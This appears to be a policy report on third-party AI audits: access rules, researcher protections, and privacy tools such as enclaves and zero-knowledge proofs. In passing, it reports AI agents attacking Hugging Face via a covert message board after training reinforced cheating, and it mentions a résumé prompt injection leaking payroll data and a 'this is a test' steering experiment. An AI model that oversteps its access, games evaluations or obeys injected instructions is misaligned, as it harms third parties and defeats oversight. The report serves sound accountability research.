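The privacy rules are stricter still for harms researchers, who must not intentionally use other people's data. If a flaw exposes such data, they must stop testing, report the flaw and delete every copy. Someone who discovers that a chatbot reveals strangers' medical details could safely report it, but could not study the exposed records to see whose details had leaked. The rule sensibly protects those strangers, but it leaves the company to work out how many people were affected.

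Klyman and colleagues reviewed the policies of seven AI companies and found that none offered researchers comprehensive protection, and that most existing protections covered traditional security flaws, such as unauthorised access to accounts. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to some academic safety research after reading a draft of the 2024 proposal. Anthropic later began paying people who found general methods for getting past its safeguards in high-risk areas such as weapons and cybersecurity. A researcher who found that Claude treated job applicants unequally would not have qualified for payment under that description.

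This is some of the clearest evidence that a shared demand can produce uneven results, although it does not prove that companies meant to favour one group. Companies already had programmes for rewarding people who report security flaws, so extending them was easier than designing something new. The law also favours security research. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) reports a warning from Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council that researchers who study bias, discrimination and other harmful outputs could face undue liability unless legal protections for software testing explicitly cover those problems.

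Supporters hope that limited voluntary protections will lead to larger commitments. ARVA, the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, argues that the protections could help organisations learn to turn reports of harm into improvements, and so lead to deeper change. Longpre and colleagues also cite the view that a patchwork of such policies can make a company look open while other obstacles remain. Klyman and colleagues want policymakers to require the protections if companies do not adopt them. That would make the protections more reliable, but it would not give auditors model internals or outcome data.

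Since then, *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) has compared 12 existing systems for reporting flaws and found that only three accepted anonymous reports and only one gave guidance on child sexual abuse material. The paper also presents a new system, developed with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others, that accepts every kind of flaw and can send one report to several organisations. Harms auditors and frontier testers can both use it, but they first need enough access to find a flaw.

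### One audit presented as another

A company that grants one kind of access may describe its product simply as "independently audited". Suppose a recruitment assistant runs on a language model that outside testers have examined for cyber abilities and deception. An employer who sees the word "audited" may assume that someone has checked how the assistant treats women. An employer could also mistake a bias audit for a security check. A recruitment agent with an impact ratio of 0.95 could still leak the payroll database to anyone who hides instructions in a résumé.

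In September 2026, CDT warned that a badly designed system of outside assessment could neglect harms, overlook the most important ways in which risks arise, or protect AI companies more than the public. The last two failures would worry frontier testers as much as harms auditors. CDT's example was a harms audit, under New York's hiring law, that looked more thorough than it was. The warning is therefore more an argument against any requirement that mainly produces a certificate than against frontier testing.

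More access alone would not solve this problem. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* examines how to make evaluation results useful now that leading companies have promised to give evaluators access. Its distinction between access and evidence applies to both groups. An evaluator could spend six months with a model's weights without ever testing it on a job application, and a researcher could receive a million hiring decisions without knowing which ones the tool had made.

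Readers can protect themselves by asking what the researchers measured and what claims those measurements support. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) takes both questions from her scientific training. If an audit report answered them on its first page, a company would find it much harder to pass off one kind of audit as another.

Companies still strongly influence what gets measured. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), a group of leading developers, describes outside assessment as a way to confirm claims about critical safety abilities and safeguards, "where appropriate". This description suits frontier testing reasonably well, but it does not fit audits for hiring discrimination well.

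Abdu and Jacobs (2026) argue in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* that companies and governments present AI evaluations as if they were formal standards. Experts in a field usually agree on formal standards through a recognised process. AI evaluations often lack that agreement, and the companies that sell AI help to design and promote them. Authority over decisions then moves from experts in civil rights, consumer protection or privacy to experts in AI.

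Abdu and Jacobs's concern seems justified when an AI company scores its own model for "fairness" and nobody asks which law or group the score refers to. But it applies to bias benchmarks as well as to tests of dangerous abilities, so replacing those tests with more fairness scores would not solve it. They also base their case largely on policy language and the history of standards, which cannot show how often an evaluation has displaced a civil rights audit.

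NPR and Mowshowitz both describe OpenAI's pilot for embedded assessors as narrower than Sam Altman's pledge. The pilot shows that a company can deliver less than it announced, but it is poor evidence that companies use one group of auditors to keep out the other. Frontier testers got less than they expected, but OpenAI did not offer harms auditors anything instead, and one of the assessors, Transluce, also studies harm to chatbot users.

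The record of legislatures is mixed too. In the US, the Justice Department rejected the guidelines behind the four-fifths rule a week after President Trump's order on early access to frontier models. The department gave constitutional reasons that had nothing to do with frontier models, and it might well have reached the same conclusion without the order, though the timing makes it look like a trade of one kind of oversight for another. The EU, meanwhile, passed both kinds of law, giving researchers a right to platform data and its own officials a right to examine general-purpose models.

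### Money, staff and legislative time

More money could settle many of the practical disputes, but not how many people should hold a dangerous model's weights or how long a company should keep someone's confessions to a chatbot. The Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies and civil society groups, says that assessing AI requires both paid firms and independent researchers, among others, and calls on policymakers to invest in the field.

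Frontier testers also complain of scarce resources, despite the attention they receive. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack resources or if their findings have little influence on companies' decisions. Apollo's principles concentrate on loss of control, which is sensible for a specialist organisation, but they would be a poor template for a law meant to cover all the harms AI can cause.

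The two sets of demands are most likely to compete for staff at companies that make chatbots, because the same company holds both the model and the conversations. The engineers who set up a helpful-only version of the model for a cyber test may also have to prepare usage data for a study of self-harm. Longpre and colleagues suggest that some researchers' applications go unanswered because companies have assigned few people to handle them. There is less overlap with hiring tools, because an employer's personnel department can extract last year's decisions without help from the developer's engineers.

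Legislators can similarly divide their attention by setting separate duties for the organisations that build models and those that use them. Illinois requires yearly audits of frontier developers, and it could still require outcome data from employers under another law. It is harder to predict whether legislators will return to the subject after passing a first law, and the Illinois law is too new to offer much evidence.

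## Ways to give access without handing over user data or weights

An auditor rarely needs to keep a copy of the evidence. An auditor calculating the share of women a tool rejected needs only two correct counts, and one studying a model's activations needs only the activations for the prompts in the experiment. Structured access lets an auditor run analyses on a model or dataset without receiving a copy. *Structured access* (2022) proposed this for cloud-hosted AI models, so that a developer could let approved researchers inspect or modify a model while limiting what they learned about how to rebuild it.

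### Experiments on the developer's servers

An outside tester could repeat Anthropic's steering experiment through a research interface by writing a short program. The program would send 200 prompts to the model and subtract the direction for "this is a test" from the activations at one layer as the model generates its answers. The developer's server would run the program and return only the answers.

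*NNsight and NDIF* (2024) describes a working service that lets many researchers share one running copy of a large model. It hosts models whose weights are already public, so it mainly saves researchers the cost of computers. A developer could build a similar service for a model whose weights it wants to keep secret.

The weights stay on the server, but the results can reveal some information about them. A language model scores every possible next token by multiplying the activations of its last layer by a set of weights. If that layer had only two activations, every list of scores would be a mixture of the same two lists, and a tester could detect this after collecting three lists of scores. The same method reveals the number of activations in a real layer, which has thousands. Charnock and colleagues warn that access to activations and gradients could expose more, possibly even the weights.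 A company can reduce the risk by limiting the number of queries, but this also limits the experiments testers can run.

### Code written on mock data

A company can also keep a dataset on its own computers and run the auditor's code there. The auditor first gets a mock file with the same columns as the real one. For a hiring audit, the mock file might list the age, sex, score and decision for 100 invented applicants. The auditor writes code to calculate selection rates and tests it on the mock file. The company then reads the code, runs it on the real file and returns the rates. If the code would print applicants' names, the company can refuse to run it.

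Mock data doesn't reproduce the oddities in the real data. If some application forms recorded part-time years as zero, the mock records won't contain that mistake, and the auditor may never think to look for it. The auditor also has to trust that the company ran the approved code on all of the real data.

OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops PySyft, software for this kind of remote analysis, tried it on social media platforms. It worked with an initiative of the Christchurch Call, a campaign against extremist content online that followed the 2019 mosque attacks in New Zealand. At the launch, Twitter said it was supporting OpenMined's technology together with Microsoft and the New Zealand government (RNZ, 2022). OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing* reports that outside researchers later audited the recommendation systems of LinkedIn, which Microsoft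 owns, and the video site Dailymotion.

In a pilot, LinkedIn gave researchers access to about 70 million rows of data on what its system had shown people, according to OpenDP, a project that develops privacy software. The researchers could query the data but not download it. The pilot shows that a large platform can voluntarily open real users' records in this way. A regulator could require the same under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act.

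### Noise that hides a person and may hide a small group

Even totals can reveal something about one person. If an employer reports that 41 applicants disclosed a disability, and reports 40 after one woman withdraws, anyone who knows that she withdrew learns that she had disclosed one. The Christchurch Call researchers used differential privacy to prevent this. It adds random noise to each published figure, so that including or removing any one person hardly changes the chance of any result. If *D* and *D*′ are two files that differ by one person, *M* is the method that produces the noisy figure, and *S* is any set of possible results, then:

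P(*M*(*D*) is in *S*) ≤ e^ε × P(*M*(*D*′) is in *S*)

A smaller ε gives more privacy. If ε is 0.1, e^ε is about 1.11, so including a person can make a result at most 11% more likely. For a count of people, a common method adds noise with an average size of 1/ε, which here is 10. About 95% of the time, this noise changes the count by no more than 30.

Suppose a hiring tool selected 1,000 of 5,000 applicants from one group and 10 of 50 from another, and the group sizes are public. Both selection rates are 20%. If the noise adds 10 to each count of selected applicants, the large group's rate becomes 20.2% and the small group's becomes 40%.

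| Privacy setting | Noise, 95% of the time | Published rate for 1,000 of 5,000 | Published rate for 10 of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 1 (weaker privacy) | Up to 3 people either way | 19.9% to 20.1% | 14% to 26% |
| ε = 0.1 (stronger privacy) | Up to 30 people either way | 19.4% to 20.6% | Below 0% to 80% |

A group of 50 is hard to audit even with exact counts, because chance typically moves the number selected by about three. With ε at 0.1, the noise added for privacy is several times larger and would hide almost any discrimination. People in small groups therefore lose the protection of an audit first, and New York's rules already let auditors leave many of them out.

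An auditor can pool several years of decisions to make the groups larger, or accept weaker privacy. Asking more questions doesn't help, because the privacy losses add up. Ten questions about the same people at ε = 0.1 each have the same total privacy loss as one question at ε = 1. The auditor knows how large the noise is likely to be and can report the uncertainty. But differential privacy protects people only from those who read the results. The company still holds the original records, and the auditor must trust it not to alter them.

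### Adding up labels that nobody can read

Applicants who would not tell an employer their race might disclose it for an audit if the employer could never see the answer. Secure computation lets several computers calculate a total from these answers without any of the computers being able to read them.

One method splits each label into two random-looking numbers. In the table below, a label of 1 means the applicant belongs to group B. The applicant's device sends one server a random number from 0 to 99 and sends a second server the number that makes the two add up to the label. Sums keep only their last two digits, so 101 counts as 1.

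| Selected applicant | Label | Number sent to server X | Number sent to server Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 37 | 64 |
| Ben | 0 | 82 | 18 |
| Chloe | 1 | 15 | 86 |
| Total | 2 | 34 | 68 |

The employer tells both servers whom the tool selected, and each server adds up its numbers for those people. The totals, 34 and 68, add up to 102, which counts as 2. The auditor learns that two of the three people selected belong to group B, but not which two. Repeating the sum for all applicants gives the number in group B, which the auditor can use to calculate the group's selection rate.

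Applicants have to trust the operators of the two servers not to compare numbers. The total itself can also reveal someone's label, as it would if the tool had selected only Ana, so an audit may need differential privacy as well. The method can't supply labels for people who decline to give any.

### Secure rooms on company premises

Some investigations need someone to read raw records and follow up on whatever looks strange. A company can let auditors do this in a secure room, where they work on its computers and take away only notes the company has checked.

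MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes an on-site investigation at OpenAI after the company's systems attacked Hugging Face. Over six days, Ryan Greenblatt, Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk used about 1,300 transcripts to reconstruct a message board that the AI agents had used. They would have struggled to write code for this in advance on mock transcripts, because they did not know what they would find.

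The visitors were on site, but the scope they had agreed with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour arose during training. OpenAI published its own account of this the same day, acknowledging that training had reinforced complex cheating. The visitors could not check that account.

Apollo Research has proposed that outsiders also examine training runs. According to MINT Research, the outsiders would read the model's reasoning on machines the developer controls, with a limit on how fast data can leave. An auditor could then send out a short report but not a million transcripts. This protects the developer's secrets well, but the developer could watch everything the auditor does.

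### Testers have secrets too

A company that sees an outside test can train its next model to pass it. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) therefore argues that evaluators need privacy as much as developers do. The paper compares the problem to Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. Volkswagen's cars recognised the official test from signs such as speed and steering wheel position, and changed how their emission controls worked. An AI company usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the system under test, so it would not need to detect the test automatically.

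Logged test questions could end up in the company's training data by accident, and its next model would then score higher without being any safer. Some developers offer not to store customers' prompts, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an evaluator could verify this. The makers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, gave OpenAI's o3 model only "semi-private" questions and held back the fully private set. Cybersecurity test questions may also contain information that would be dangerous in the wrong hands.

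Evaluators who keep their methods secret from developers may miss problems. After ARC tested one of its models, Anthropic said that it could have helped ARC find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about ARC's approach. Bucknall and colleagues accept that developers often know best how to test their own models, but would rather give evaluators more access and information than make evaluators reveal their methods. They also suggest that an independent body could accredit evaluators, because secret tests are harder for other researchers to criticise.

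Most arrangements researchers had proposed by 2025 protected only the developer. For instance, when an auditor sends code to run on a company's model, the company reads the code first. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that a neutral organisation could see both sides' secrets and run the test, although developers might not want to give up that much control.

### How a hardware enclave works

A hardware enclave does a similar job to the neutral organisation. It is a sealed part of a computer that even the computer's owner should not be able to look into. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how a developer and an evaluator can use one:

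1. One of them starts the enclave on a rented cloud computer. The chip encrypts everything in the enclave's memory with a temporary key that the cloud company cannot read.
2. The enclave calculates a hash of its software, a short fingerprint that would change if anyone altered the program. It signs the hash with a key derived from secrets that the manufacturer built into the chip.
3. Both sides check the signature and compare the hash with that of the software they agreed to use. Each includes a fresh random number in its request, so nobody can reuse an old signature.
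4. The developer uploads the model and the evaluator uploads the questions, both encrypted. Each side also submits code, which the other must approve.
5. The enclave runs the test, sends the results to whoever the two sides agreed should get them, and shuts down.

Either side's code may contain trade secrets, so the developer can hide parts of its code if software confirms that those parts use only functions from an approved list. The list could allow adding and multiplying numbers but not opening a network connection. The evaluator can then approve the code without reading all of it, because the hidden parts cannot send the questions out.

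### From GPT-2 to Gemini

OpenMined first tried this in 2024 with Anthropic and staff from the UK's AISI. In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report that neither side risked real secrets in that test. The 2026 pilot used a commercial model and unpublished questions.

| | 2024 pilot | 2026 pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2, an old public model that stood in for Anthropic's | Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
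| Questions | Five rows from a biology dataset | Unused prompts from AILuminate, a safety test; separately, a private set from Singapore's AI Safety Institute |
| Evaluator | AISI | AVERI; separately, the Singapore institute |
| Cloud company | Microsoft | Google |
| What the public learned | That the process worked, and how long it took | That the process worked, but not how Gemini scored |

The AILuminate prompts covered dangers such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Only AVERI decrypted and graded Gemini's answers. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) state in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts".

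The technical report, which all three co-wrote, is more cautious. It says an enclave is secure as long as the cloud company and the chip maker do not collude, but in this pilot Google was both the cloud company and the company being tested. Google's services signed and verified the report that identified the enclave's software, and nobody outside Google could fully rebuild the operating system to check it. AVERI knowingly accepted these limits, and also accepted that it could not inspect all of Gemini's code, because some was proprietary, or confirm that the code used only approved functions.

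AVERI's questions were therefore better protected than they would have been by a promise not to keep logs, but the protection still depended partly on Google. Using another company's cloud would reduce that dependence, but Google would then have to put its weights on a competitor's computers.

The model fitted on a single graphics chip, but the largest models need many, and the timing of messages between chips could leak information about the model. The pilots also tested only answers to prompts, although an enclave could in principle run a probe or fine-tune a model.

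Auditors who study harms could use enclaves when both the model and the outcome data are confidential. MLCommons, the organisation behind AILuminate, also runs MedPerf, a platform that tests medical AI on data that stays at the hospital. Trask and colleagues report that MedPerf has used a Google enclave to evaluate encrypted medical imaging models. NIST is working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both developers and data owners, and plans to use the results in voluntary standards.

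### Is the public using the model that passed?

A developer could pass a test with one model and release another. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes using enclaves to prevent this. After a test, the enclave publishes a signed record that links the hashes of the model and the test to the result. When a member of the public later uses the model, it runs in another enclave, which checks that the model's hash matches the record. The user gets a signed statement that the answer came from the model with the published result. If the answer is harmful, the user can use this statement to show a regulator what the audit missed.

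The prototype ran a compressed version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on an ordinary processor. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $2.61 on similar hardware without an enclave and $0.12 on a graphics chip. The newer enclaves in the Gemini pilot include a graphics chip, and the protection itself slows them by less than 5%, so cost is now a much smaller obstacle.

Users must still trust the chip maker. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on several makers' enclaves, so each user can rely on the maker they trust. This makes a false result less likely, but a flaw in any enclave could leak the model or the questions.

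### Proofs that need no trusted chip

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In an audit, the company first publishes a hash of its model's weights, which commits it to that model. The auditor specifies a test, and the company runs it and returns the result with a proof that the committed weights produced it. The auditor can check the proof without seeing the weights, and a company that cheated would have almost no chance of producing a valid one. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes such a proof for a language model's score on a stated set of texts.

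*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) extends this to training. The company also commits to its training data, proves that the model came from that data, and then answers the auditor's questions about the data or the model. An auditor in Rotterdam could have asked how many training records concerned people under 27, which the journalists learned only because the city published the data by accident. However, the method reveals the model's structure, and the proof would still be valid if someone had falsified the records beforehand.

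Proofs for large models require a lot of computing. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) calls them computationally prohibitive for models with tens of billions of weights. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) had already built a system for DeepSeek-V3, a far larger model, and concluded that such proofs are feasible, though still computationally intensive. The two conclusions can both be right if a company could prove a few answers but not the thousands a typical test needs. Proving how a company trained a model is harder still, because training takes much longer and is partly random.

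Harms auditors may therefore benefit before frontier testers do, because many scoring tools are small. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a system that proves a decision tree met fairness constraints in training while keeping the tree and data secret. Rotterdam's model consisted of 500 decision trees. But a model that is fair in training may not stay fair in use. Amsterdam's corrected model looked fair in development, then treated the next group of applicants differently.

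For now, the choice between proofs and enclaves depends mostly on whom the auditor is willing to trust. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends proofs for occasional audits in which the auditor wants to rely on cryptography alone and keep evidence that others can recheck. It recommends enclaves where everyone is willing to trust the hardware. Proofs also protect evaluators' privacy less. Bucknall and colleagues found that the proposals they examined assumed the company could see the whole audit.

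### Who chooses the auditor, and who sees the result

These tools ease the conflicts over privacy and security. An employer could let an auditor calculate selection rates without releasing applicants' records, and a developer could let an evaluator run secret questions without sharing the model's weights. Privacy and security are now weaker reasons for companies to refuse all access, at least for smaller models and simple statistics.

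These access methods do much less to ensure that results are published. AVERI gave Google a confidential report on Gemini, and the public got no score. An enclave sends results only to the people both sides have agreed on, so a developer can make secrecy a condition of taking part. The developer can also block a test by refusing to approve the evaluator's code.

Faster computers can't do much about timing either. The 2024 pilot took 28 minutes, even with everyone on the same call, but the enclave needed only 71 seconds to receive the files, run the test and return the results. The people involved spent the rest of the time agreeing on what to run. In 2026, the main obstacles were again legal agreements and code review. An enclave also can't make a developer hand over a model before its release date.

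The developer usually still chooses the auditor. AVERI took no payment for the Gemini pilot and refuses cash from frontier AI companies, but it accepts free use of models from several of them, including Google DeepMind. Its director, Miles Brundage, has suggested that companies could pay into a common fund or pay for an audit without choosing the auditor.

From January 2028, an Illinois law will require large frontier developers to publish a summary of the yearly audits it mandates, according to MINT Research. But a company that commissions its own audit can still choose the auditor.
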